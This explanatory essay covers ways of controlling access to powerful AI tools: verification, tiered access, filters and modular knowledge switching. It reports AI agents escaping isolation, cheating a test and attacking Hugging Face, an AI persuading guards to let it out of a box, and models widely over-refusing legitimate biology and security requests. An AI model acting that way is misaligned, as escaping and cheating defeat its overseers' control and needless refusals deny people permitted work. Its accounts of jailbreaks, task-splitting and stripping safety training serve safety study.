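# Controlling who may use powerful AI tools: verification, licensing, tiered access and the power of gatekeepers

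## What danger remains when the AI is only a tool?

Operator control is the practice of limiting who may use a powerful AI system, and on what terms. Its rationale is that a system with no purposes of its own still works for whoever uses it. Proposals draw on four controls. Customer verification, often called know-your-customer or KYC, means checking who customers are, whom they act for and what they want the system for. Structured access lets people use a model only through a service the developer runs, and its tiered form gives better-vetted users more capability or looser restrictions. Usage monitoring means recording and analysing what people do with the system, so that the developer can detect abuse and withdraw access. Licensing would require anyone using a given class of system to have permission from a public authority. The gatekeeper is the company or state that decides who gets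 access.

The case for these controls is clearest for one sort of AI. A tool AI gives answers or performs bounded tasks on request and does not pursue goals of its own over time. An oracle is a tool AI that only answers questions; Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), defined it as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering them. An agent, by contrast, plans and acts over many steps towards a goal. A translation program is a tool. A program that takes the instruction "get me to Lisbon cheaply", then searches, compares and pays, is an agent. The operator is whoever directs the system: a person, a firm, a government, or the developer when it runs its own model. (Some developers use the word more narrowly.)

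Misuse is harm that the operator intends, whereas misalignment is harm caused by a system pursuing aims that nobody gave it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that misuse presupposes a kind of alignment between what the AI brings about and what its user wants. A system that follows instructions perfectly is therefore also more useful to someone who wants to poison people.

### An old remark about owners

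The people who first studied oracles as a safety measure knew that a harmless oracle could have a harmful owner, but they did not dwell on it. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong granted that owners could use oracles "in selfish or destructive ways", then turned to whether the oracle itself was a danger. The rest of the paper discusses how to confine a superintelligent question-answerer physically, limit its output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and catch it in a lie.

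One of Armstrong's arguments makes the problem of owners worse than he acknowledged. He wanted to show that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and neo-Nazis each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, he argued, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the machines would all differ. If the same groups each designed a safe oracle, they would all specify an AI that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. Armstrong wrote that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is irrelevant to the design. He considered this a huge advantage, because human values take a great deal of description and the builders of an oracle can leave them out.

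Leaving values out of an AI makes its designers' job easier, but a machine that Hitler and Gandhi would both accept works equally well for both. The person asking the questions has to supply the values that the designers left out.

Bostrom also notes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an oracle might be misused even if it works as intended (p. 148), according to Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 15* (2014). By the same summary, he doubts that oracles are obviously the safest type of AI, partly because of dependence on a single human (p. 150).

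### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument for operator control goes as follows.

1. The tool adopts no aims of its own.
2. Its effects therefore depend on the aims of its operator.
3. Some operators have harmful aims, including aims that take years to carry out.
4. The tool adds materially to what those operators can do.
5. So a safe design needs a further limit, either on the tool's outputs or on its operators.

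The claim that a tool has no aims is the most disputed of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected it. In a passage that Grace reprints, he argues that an AI has to decide what to learn, how to process it and which of countless possible responses to give. Hitting so narrow a target, he says, takes a powerful optimisation process. A man who tells you the time also acts on goals, as when he bought the watch or turned his head, but they are too much in the background for him to notice. Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* describes an optimiser that is much stronger than humans and lacks their values as very scary, "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'". If he is right, boxing does not help much either. Armstrong reports experiments in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded his human guard to let him out in three of five attempts, although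 the guard would have earned $10 by refusing.

The most developed reply is Scientist AI, a system that would only estimate how probable an answer is, given a question. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into three components: affordances, meaning the ability to act in the world; goal-directedness, meaning a preference for one outcome over another; and intelligence. They claim that dangerous agency needs all three. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could act only by reporting probabilities, and it would be trained only to explain its data, to keep it from having goals.

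A follow-up puts this in mathematical form. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that training never reward the system for what its answers bring about in the world. They then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained candidates that score equally well on the training objective, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ measures how far training can raise that share. $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be modest because nothing in training selects for such coordination. These are plausibility arguments, since the theorem supplies the product but does not show that the factors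 are small for any existing system. The paper also gives only requirements, not a finished algorithm, for sorting the training data into facts and mere claims.

So "the tool adopts no aims" describes a design goal, and it fits today's chatbots poorly. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a language model trained only to model human text has no goals in their sense, but that developers typically add some through later training.

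### How much depends on the operator

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) observes that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. Assuming an AI can be a tool with no goals of its own, it is natural to infer that the user's aims determine what happens. Grace notes more generally that goal-directedness and human oversight are substitutes, so the more a person directs a machine, the less it needs to direct itself.

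An operator's intentions don't fully determine whether a tool does harm. An honest answer can be wrong, and a well-meaning operator may cause harm by acting on it. A forecast can also change what it predicts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI whose predictions about an election influence the result, which could happen whatever the operator intended. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) lists mistakes and structural harms alongside misuse and misalignment. Structural harms may arise when machine actions replace human ones on a large scale and are faster and more alike than the actions they replaced. Vetting operators does little to prevent any of these unintended harms. The argument needs only the narrower premise that when harm from a tool is deliberate, the intention is the operator's.

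Some people want to do terrible things, and an AI system that never looks past its current answer could still help them carry out a long campaign. Joseph Carlsmith explains why in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Humans and their institutions have long-term objectives, and a short-sighted system can perform sub-tasks for them, including drawing up a long-term plan. A system that only answers questions could produce a ten-year scheme for seizing a country, and its operator could then pursue that scheme over the ten years. If the tool is powerful enough, the argument doesn't depend on there being many operators with both such aims and the means to act on a plan.

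A pocket calculator is a superhuman oracle in a narrow field (Bostrom's example, relayed by Grace), and nobody vets people who buy one. Added capability is therefore a reason for concern only above some threshold, and for some skills current systems seem to be well past the calculator. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions AI runs by OpenAI that found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that let someone with limited access to a machine gain more. Finding flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both defence and attack, because the search is much the same whether the person who orders it plans to fix the flaws or exploit them.

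Cost will not keep such abilities rare for long if the trends in that report continue. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This is an extrapolation, and costs would fall for defenders too. Even so, relying on price to limit access is a poor substitute for deciding who should have it.

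### Why good answers are not limit enough

The conclusion might fail in one way even if every premise holds. Perhaps a capable enough tool could find answers that help decent people and are useless to everyone else, so nobody would need to check who was asking.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with game theory. It starts with an example in which the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 declined to help a user make a coworker unhappy. When the user instead claimed to fear such treatment from a coworker and asked what tactics to expect, the chatbot supplied a list, so a bully could get the same list by posing as a victim.

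Their model has a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and an AI that must give both the same advice because it cannot tell them apart. The players know the payoffs but may lack the computing power to work out their best strategies. Now let the AI publish the defender's best strategy, which is a mix of moves with a probability for each. The attacker can read off the set $I$ of moves she might make and the set $J$ of his own moves that do best against her mix. In almost all such games the two sets are the same size, and his best mix $q$ is the only solution of the linear equations

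$$A_{I,J}\,q = v\mathbf{1}, \qquad \mathbf{1}^{\top}q = 1,$$

where $A$ is the table of payoffs and $v$ is the value of the game, the average result when both sides play their best. Solving linear equations is within his means even when finding the strategy from scratch was not. It follows that an AI which gives the defender all she needs in every game also gives the attacker all he needs in every game.

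A smaller example in the same paper concerns information instead of computing power. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and two people each choose one place to search. If exactly one of them chooses correctly, that person takes it all. Otherwise they split it. Without advice, each can expect half. If only the defender learns where the treasure is, her expected share rises to three quarters. If both learn, her expected share is half, the same as without advice.

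Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because "helpful" and "harmful" have exact meanings there, and they do not claim that most real conflicts are zero-sum. Their theorem rules out perfect help but does not rule out partial help. They construct a game in which revealing part of the information gives the defender the greatest possible benefit and the attacker none. Choosing outputs carefully can therefore sometimes work, though how far output filters can go in practice is a separate question. The theorem does establish that the conflict disappears once the AI can give its advice to the defender alone. Customer verification tries to make this possible by finding out beforehand whether the defender or the attacker is asking.

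Bengio and colleagues accept that their own design, Scientist AI, needs a further limit. They wrote in 2025 that a user could exploit the system's theories and inferences to design bioweapons, improve explosives, produce tailored propaganda or work out strategies for suppressing an opposition. They propose a guardrail, a second copy of the AI that estimates the probability of harm from a question or answer and blocks it above a set threshold. But they say technical solutions alone cannot solve any of these problems, and they call for legislation, regulation, legal incentives and international treaties. This is a substantial concession, since their whole proposal is a technical design. They do not withdraw it in their 2026 proof, which expressly excludes humans who deliberately put an honest predictor to harmful use.

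### If the tool does not stay a tool

Tool design is meant to deal with aims that might arise in the machine, while controls on operators are meant to deal with the aims of the people using it. This approach assumes that the system stays a tool.

An operator can use a tool AI to build an agent without changing the model. In the method described in the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the operator repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, has ordinary software carry out each answer, and includes the result in the next question. This loop is an agent even though the model inside it is not, and a user might build one inadvertently. The follow-up proof also does not cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

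Commercial pressure also favors agents over tools. Carlsmith expects people to want systems with long horizons for long tasks, such as running factories. Genewein and colleagues expect that where a job still needs a human, the human will become an economic bottleneck, which increases the pressure to automate that part too. A developer may therefore stop offering a tool long before anyone has shown that its agents are safe.

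In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI was running the tests under reduced safeguards, mainly on a research model it had kept in-house. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, left messages for one another in a software repository on OpenAI's network and reached the internet through it. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers. OpenAI speaks of "dangerous actions that no human directed". A review by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

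These were agents that nobody had presented as tools, so the case neither supports nor weakens the argument about operators of tools. But vetting customers would have changed nothing, because there was no customer. OpenAI was running the agents itself to measure what its models could do and decide what safeguards they needed, and a check on its identity and intentions would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's security monitoring of its own systems raised the alarm on 19 July, when it flagged unusual use of credentials about a week after the agents had got into Hugging Face.

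## Why is it not enough for the tool to refuse harmful requests?

Instead of checking who uses a tool, a developer can try to block harmful requests by training the model to refuse them or by filtering the questions going in and the answers coming out. The filter is usually a second, smaller AI model called a classifier. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI is also a filter.

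Neither method requires information about the user, so nobody has to show a passport or prove that they work in a laboratory, and the developer doesn't end up with a file linking names to questions. A filter also applies to customers who passed every background check and later turned malicious.

Filters have also become hard to trick. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside tester's harmful one-off requests about cyberattacks, some of which used one of 30 publicly known tricks for getting round safeguards. Outsiders in a bounty programme found no universal trick in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test,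 though, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule them all out. Even a filter that nobody could trick would have to judge requests by their text.

### The same words from different people

The text of a request may not show whether answering it would do harm, because that can depend on who is asking and why. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, illustrates this with the question "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine researcher has good reason to ask it, and so does someone who intends harm. Medicine has many such cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

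Letting users explain themselves does not reliably prevent mistaken refusals, and can make them more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests that student teams made to three language models during a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to be useful. For system hardening, which means closing off a computer's weak points, they refused 43.8%. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. This can't be entirely because students mentioned authorisation mostly when asking for alarming things, since the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed those statements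 and asked for the same tasks again.

Campbell and colleagues regard this as a failure, since authorisation in real security work is explicit and auditable. But nobody can audit a claim typed into a chat window. An attacker can easily type the same words, so a model that became less strict in response would be very easy to fool. The three models date from 2024 and current refusal rates may be quite different, but the difficulty with unverified claims remains.

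### A harmful plan in harmless pieces

A person can also split a harmful project into questions that are each ordinary. Wybitul points out that safety systems that would refuse the whole request do not refuse the parts. This can happen even if the filter classifies every question correctly, because the harm comes from combining the answers, which the person may do only in their own notes.

Checking more context helps up to a point. The classifiers on Fable 5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can detect a plan that someone lays out in one place. They can't detect what a person has learned elsewhere or means to do next week. A developer can monitor for patterns across many sessions, or it can refuse the ordinary questions too, which denies answers to everyone who asks them for ordinary reasons.

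### Who gets turned away

Fable 5 shows how large that problem can be. When one of its classifiers fires, a less capable model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after Fable 5's release triggered the switch. At launch the replacement was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now lists Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. For requests aimed at building rival language models, Anthropic had planned to degrade the answers without telling the user. It dropped the secrecy within about a day of the launch after an outcry, according to the Understanding AI article.

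Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model, because a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months and because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

In July, outside researchers Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and 20.0% of a set about published biomedical research. On RareBench, where the task is to name likely rare diseases from a list of symptoms, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of any of these sets. The refused questions were not especially hard. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, the other three models all answered 215 correctly.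 Rewording also helped little, as Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the RareBench cases it had refused before when the researchers removed a sentence casting it as a doctor's assistant.

Okonkwo and colleagues were puzzled to find no sign of rerouting in 1,945 refusals. This was because they used Anthropic's programming interface, where, as Anthropic explains, rerouting happens only if the customer sets it up. They were also puzzled that the refusal rates seemed far too high for a filter that Anthropic said would fire in under 5% of sessions. But the launch announcement did say that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back, and biology is a small part of what people ask. Wybitul estimated from an earlier sample of a million Claude conversations that about 3% concerned biology of any kind. A filter can therefore fire in under 5% of sessions and still make the model nearly useless to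 one profession.

In early August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported that fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its own tests. The change mainly helped clinicians and people with health or classroom questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. Fallbacks also affect security workers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, conceded at launch that some legitimate security work might be routed away. On its help page, the company still tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in that field.

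A stricter filter isn't necessarily more accurate. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set described nearly the same task, but the first targeted a harmless human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third one from a toxin or an especially tightly regulated organism. The table shows results for five models.

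| Model | Refusals, harmless target | Refusals, most dangerous target | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless requests more than twice as often as version 4.6. It was no better at refusing dangerous ones, because version 4.6 already refused them all. All five models also refused all 15 separate requests that Weidener and colleagues had written to be unmistakably harmful. The models disagree on requests that a decent person might make. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and their scoring is limited because it counts a refusal as correct whenever the target is dangerous, even if the person asking is developing an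 antidote. Grok's score therefore measures how well it tells dangerous proteins from harmless ones, but not how well it tells people with good intentions from people with bad ones.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate filter will be wrong most of the times it fires. Assume a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 95 malicious requests and lets 5 through. It also refuses 1% of 999,900 legitimate requests, which is 9,999. The share of flags that are right is

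$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%,$$

or about 1 in 106.

The filter is still worth having if letting one malicious request through is more than about 105 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one, because it stops 95 malicious requests and refuses 9,999 legitimate ones. A request that would help someone build a biological weapon easily meets that threshold. Rerouting makes the threshold even easier to meet, because the person turned away still gets an answer from a weaker model.

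If vetting users replaces the filter and cuts malicious requests from 100 in a million to 1, then 1 gets through and nobody is refused, which beats the filter on both counts. The filter misses 5 of the 100 malicious requests, so vetting alone stops more of them only if it leaves fewer than 5 in a million. It therefore has to keep out more than the 95% that the filter catches.

| Control | Malicious requests that get through | Legitimate requests refused |
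|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 5 | 9,999 |
| Vetting only, leaving 1 malicious request | 1 | 0 |
| Vetting only, leaving 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Vetting only, leaving 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Vetting that leaves 20, plus the filter | 1 | about 10,000 |

Weaker vetting that leaves 20 malicious requests reverses the result, since four times as many get through as with the filter. Avoiding 9,999 refusals would make up for the extra 15 only if a missed malicious request were less than about 667 times as bad as a refusal. That might be true when the request is for a mean poem about a coworker, but it surely isn't when the request involves weapons.

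The zeros in the table are correct only if every legitimate user passes the vetting. If 1% of them fail the check or don't bother with it, and they ask as many questions as everyone else, vetting loses about as many legitimate requests as the filter does. The last row is also optimistic, because it is calculated as if the filter still catches 95% of the attackers who got past the vetting, and those people are probably better than average at disguising what they want.

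### What identity adds

Wybitul argues that a user's identity provides context that the text of a request lacks. Anyone can claim in a chat to be a virologist, but an institutional affiliation or a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens is much harder to fabricate. Under his proposal, the system refuses borderline requests by default, and users unlock a category of knowledge by proving they hold the right credential.

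Wybitul's case is strongest where a system already refuses. A legitimate user can either accept the refusal or go through verification and get the answer, so nobody is worse off as long as the check is strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. Where a system currently answers, Wybitul accepts that demanding credentials would burden legitimate users. He estimates that a deliberately crude policy, requiring verification for every question about pathogens, would affect 0.85% of requests. In return, someone who divides a harmful project into innocent questions would need credentials as well as clever wording.

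The 0.85% is an average over all users, but nearly all the trouble would fall on biologists, the same weakness that the Fable 5 figures exposed. Wybitul admits that some of them work in countries that don't issue the relevant certificates, and that tying real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance. He offers a framework but no experiment, so the paper's title is much more confident than the evidence warrants. The framework also depends heavily on how much a credential reveals about its holder's intentions.

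The paper's scheme needs both vetting and filters, because a user's identity matters only after a classifier has decided that an answer falls into a restricted category. The combination is attractive if vetting decides whom the filter applies to. Using the assumed numbers above, suppose that 8,000 of the 9,999 wrongly refused requests come from biologists and security workers who are willing to go through vetting, and that 1 of the 100 malicious requests comes from someone who also gets through it. If the filter exempts that group but still applies to everyone else, about 6 malicious requests get through instead of 5, and wrongful refusals fall from 9,999 to 1,999. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the additional malicious request was for.

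Anthropic already combines refusals with controls on who gets access. At launch, it offered approved cyber defenders Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It also planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filter but keep the cyber filter, which would still apply if a vetted biologist asked for help breaking into a network. For ordinary accounts on its Opus 5 models, Anthropic says it is adding "a range of account trust signals" to its safeguards so that they block fewer legitimate requests.

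## How do structured and tiered access work?

A developer can exempt some customers from a filter only while it controls the model they use. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains what that control requires, and later proposals for tiers build on it. The practice is slightly older than the name. OpenAI was already offering its GPT-3 language models to approved users through an online interface instead of publishing them, and companies that make DNA to order also screen their customers' requests.

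Shevlane points out that a trained model is both information and a tool. It is a file of numbers, called parameters, that people can copy, inspect and alter, and it does useful work when a computer runs it. A developer that publishes the file gives away both, but one that keeps the file and runs the model on users' requests gives them only the tool. Shevlane calls this arm's-length use.

### Why the developer keeps the model

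Structured access needs two kinds of control. One kind, use controls, determines who may use the system, for what and how much. Some use controls are built into the software, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, and others are procedures. A developer that doesn't want its language model used to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis.

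Modification and reproduction controls stop customers from altering the model or building their own version without the restrictions. Without them, use controls don't last long, because someone who has the model file can retrain the model to do what the developer prevented, then pass it to people the developer would have turned away.

Publishing only part of the information is a poor substitute for structured access. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane argues that no amount of shared know-how would allow the good uses while preventing the bad ones. A developer also can't take information back if it turns out to be dangerous.

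In principle, a locked model could run on the customer's own computer. The developer could encrypt the parameters so that they work only with a secret key, or make the model so sensitive to changes that retraining ruins it. But the developer can't see what happens on somebody else's machine, and Shevlane considers this approach difficult and worth trying mainly where there is no alternative, such as in a self-driving car, which can't rely on an internet connection.

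When the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can log requests, limit their number, change the rules and close accounts. Limiting requests also makes it harder to train an imitation of the model on its answers. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, adds that withdrawing access helps with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are irreversible by the time they are clear.

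Hosting doesn't prevent every modification, because some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed GPT-4's safety training this way, but notes that the provider can detect such an attack and revoke access. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that staff could test each customer's dataset first, though it warns that harmless-looking data can remove safeguards.

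### Building the tiers

OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 depended on the use. Extracting keywords from a passage was generally fine, spam was forbidden, and OpenAI judged applications that wrote social media posts case by case. Tiered access also depends on who the customer is. Shevlane mentions tiers only briefly, but Wybitul describes in some detail how they could work in biology.

The developer first sorts knowledge by risk. Existing safety rules mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, so experts would have to break each one down into the knowledge needed to work with it. For a dangerous pathogen, this includes how to obtain, grow and purify it and how to run the specialised equipment. The experts would then judge how often each piece of knowledge is used in harmless projects and how often in harmful ones. Wybitul finds a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules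 cover precursors as well as the controlled compounds themselves.

Next the developer decides what evidence each category requires. In Wybitul's example, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. He reports that commercial identity services charge a one-time fee of under $2 per user, but he gives no price for the certificates or for the experts who sort the knowledge into categories. He expects the identity check mainly to deter people and leave a trail for investigators.

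The developer then attaches the permission to an account. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how providers can attach it to an organisation, a single project or an API key, the code with which a customer's software identifies itself. Many of these controls are used for billing. OpenAI's standard usage tiers depend on how much a customer has paid, with thresholds from $5 to $1,000. That spending is not evidence that the customer should have help with pathogens.

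The system enforces access rules on each request by checking the user's account whenever an answer falls in a restricted category. If it is confident about the category and the user lacks permission, it can refuse and name the missing credential. In a borderline case, it can write the answer but record more detail and review the answer before the user sees it.

Finally, the developer has to keep checking whether the permission is still justified. It can require customers to renew their access, or let access lapse when a job is done, such as fixing one piece of software. DeepMind's paper borrows warning signs from banking, including a sudden jump in activity and a change of account owner.

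### Switching knowledge on and off

Enforcement is technically the hardest step. The most secure method is to train separate models with different knowledge and give each customer access to the right one, since users can't extract knowledge that a model never had. But a provider might need dozens of models.

Wybitul proposes a single model with expert modules, small components that each hold the knowledge of one restricted field. When someone asks about viral surface proteins, the model starts to answer and activates its virology module. A separate program detects this and checks the company's database for the user's permission. If the user doesn't have permission, the program stops the answer. An attacker who tricked the model into leaving the module off still wouldn't get the virology knowledge, because it is stored in the module.

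To build such a model, the developer would first remove the restricted knowledge from an existing one. It would then use the result to train a new model, letting examples from each restricted field change only that field's module. Wybitul had not tried this and called it entirely theoretical.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built and tested something close to it. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules beside the main component, or core, in each layer of the network. In their main experiment, virology text always changed the virology module but changed the shared parameters only about half the time. During training on ordinary text, the software sometimes switched on a random module, so that the core learned to work with or without it. The output of each layer is

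$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the core and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if that component is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. An account's permissions could simply be this row of ones and zeros. Four modules give 16 combinations from a single training run. Because the provider can set the switches before the user types anything, it doesn't have to recognise a dangerous question when one arrives, as Wybitul's design does.

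The main test used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching a module off worked about as well as training a separate model without that field's data. GRAM produced all five versions in the comparison with a fifth of the computation. Abilities removed this way were harder to restore by fine-tuning than those removed by a method that edits a finished model.

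The removal is incomplete. Roland and colleagues measure what remains by how much of its training an ordinary model needs before it predicts text in that field equally well. When only half the training data carried subject labels, the figure was 60% for GRAM and 85% for models trained on filtered data. An ideal method would score zero. They suspect that in small models much of what remains is general skill with language, and the removal became more thorough as they increased the model's size to 5 billion parameters. They have not tested GRAM on frontier models or checked whether the later training that turns a model into a chatbot would undo the separation. They also measured how well the models predict text, which is only indirect evidence of whether a model could help someone make a virus.

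*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a different approach, which leaves the knowledge in the model but trains it to give hazardous answers only after a special marker. The developer's software places the marker at the start of the reply. A user who pastes it into a question gets a refusal. The developer can easily turn access on or off, but anyone who bypasses this control can get all the hazardous knowledge.

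### Which defenders come first

In cybersecurity, restricting AI tools to keep attackers out can leave defenders waiting for permission while attackers find similar abilities in stolen models or in open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. A strategy called differential access is therefore meant to give defenders a head start.

The developer first assesses how good the model is at various cyber tasks and uses its highest score. The developer then chooses a goal, such as fixing flaws in widely used free software, and ranks the defenders who could help by how much of society relies on them and whether they can use the model competently and securely. Based on these steps, the developer chooses one of three approaches or a mix of them.

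| Approach | Risk from the model | Who gets access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower | Everyone, or many defenders, with early access, discounts and technical help | Start-ups that build security products for power companies |
| Manage Access | Medium | Vetted defenders, in tiers | Independent researchers who look for flaws in free software |
| Deny by Default | Highest | A select few, or only the developer and governments | A government team that runs test attacks for organisations without access |

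Makers of operating systems, cloud providers and large security firms have high priority for access, because one repair to an operating system protects everybody who installs it. Power and water companies matter just as much but often lack the staff to use the model safely, so the developer may do better to help their suppliers. Independent researchers and academics are skilled but numerous and hard to oversee, so they would probably be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous.

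This order of priority makes sense for reducing the total number of flaws, but it gives the best tools first to organisations that are already well defended. Schools, water utilities and hospitals are common targets and could wait a long time. They can still benefit from tools with less dangerous abilities. In 2021, attackers got into the network of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, through remote access that lacked a second login step, not through a major software flaw. An AI that checks settings for such mistakes helps defenders without helping attackers much.

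### Reviewing the purpose, or sorting the system

The access review in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* focuses more on what the customer wants to do. The developer writes a policy on which uses justify access to a dual-use ability, and applicants submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists at many universities submit plans for dual-use experiments. A separate check of the applicant could cover official identity documents, lists of known terrorists, news reports and the person's past requests to the AI. After approval, the developer monitors whether the customer's requests match the stated purpose.

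DeepMind's paper describes two ways to set up the model itself. The developer can give approved users a version with the restricted ability, through a separate secured connection, and give everyone else a version without it. Or it can give everyone the full version and check permission only when somebody tries to use the restricted ability. The second approach spares people who never need that ability from review, but the developer has to detect every attempt to use it. The paper does not recommend one over the other and describes access control in AI as an emerging area.

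Toh and Jain assign whole AI systems to tiers, rather than individual abilities within a system. The first tier, AI for Learning, contains deliberately limited systems that anyone may use anonymously or download. The middle tier, AI for Exploration, is for research and development and requires registration, identity checks and usage records, which become stricter as capability rises. The top tier, Full-Scale Frontier AI, is open only to vetted organisations, with full logging and no public downloads.

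Each system gets a tier from 1 to 3 on four scales: its capability $C$, its autonomy $A$, the consequences of failure in its field $D$, and an indicator $S$ for its declared use and demonstrated safety. The highest result decides:

$$T = \max\{T_C(C),\, T_A(A),\, T_D(D),\, T_S(S)\}.$$

A maths tutor built on a frontier model would therefore be in the top tier even if its maker offered it only to schools. A declared purpose can raise a system's tier but never lower it, so a developer can't get a powerful system into a lower tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain also want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers, whereas DeepMind's review leaves the decision to the developer.

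The rule is hard to cheat but crude. A modest program that controls a water company's pumps would be placed in the top tier because of where it operates. And because the tier applies to the whole system, a customer who needs one frontier ability would seemingly face the vetting meant for all of them. Under Toh and Jain's equations, access should narrow as risk rises, but the equations don't specify by how much, so a regulator would still have to decide where each boundary lies.

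### One hospital, three tiers

Suppose a hospital has four security staff, and a routine scan finds 60 known flaws in its computers, far more than the staff can fix this week. Suppose also that an AI developer offers three tiers of cyber access and reviews applications roughly as DeepMind's paper suggests.

An ordinary account requires the staff to verify only an email address and a payment card. The AI explains the flaws, checks the firewall settings and summarises the logs, but it refuses when they ask it to show that an attacker could use the flaw in the patient-records server.

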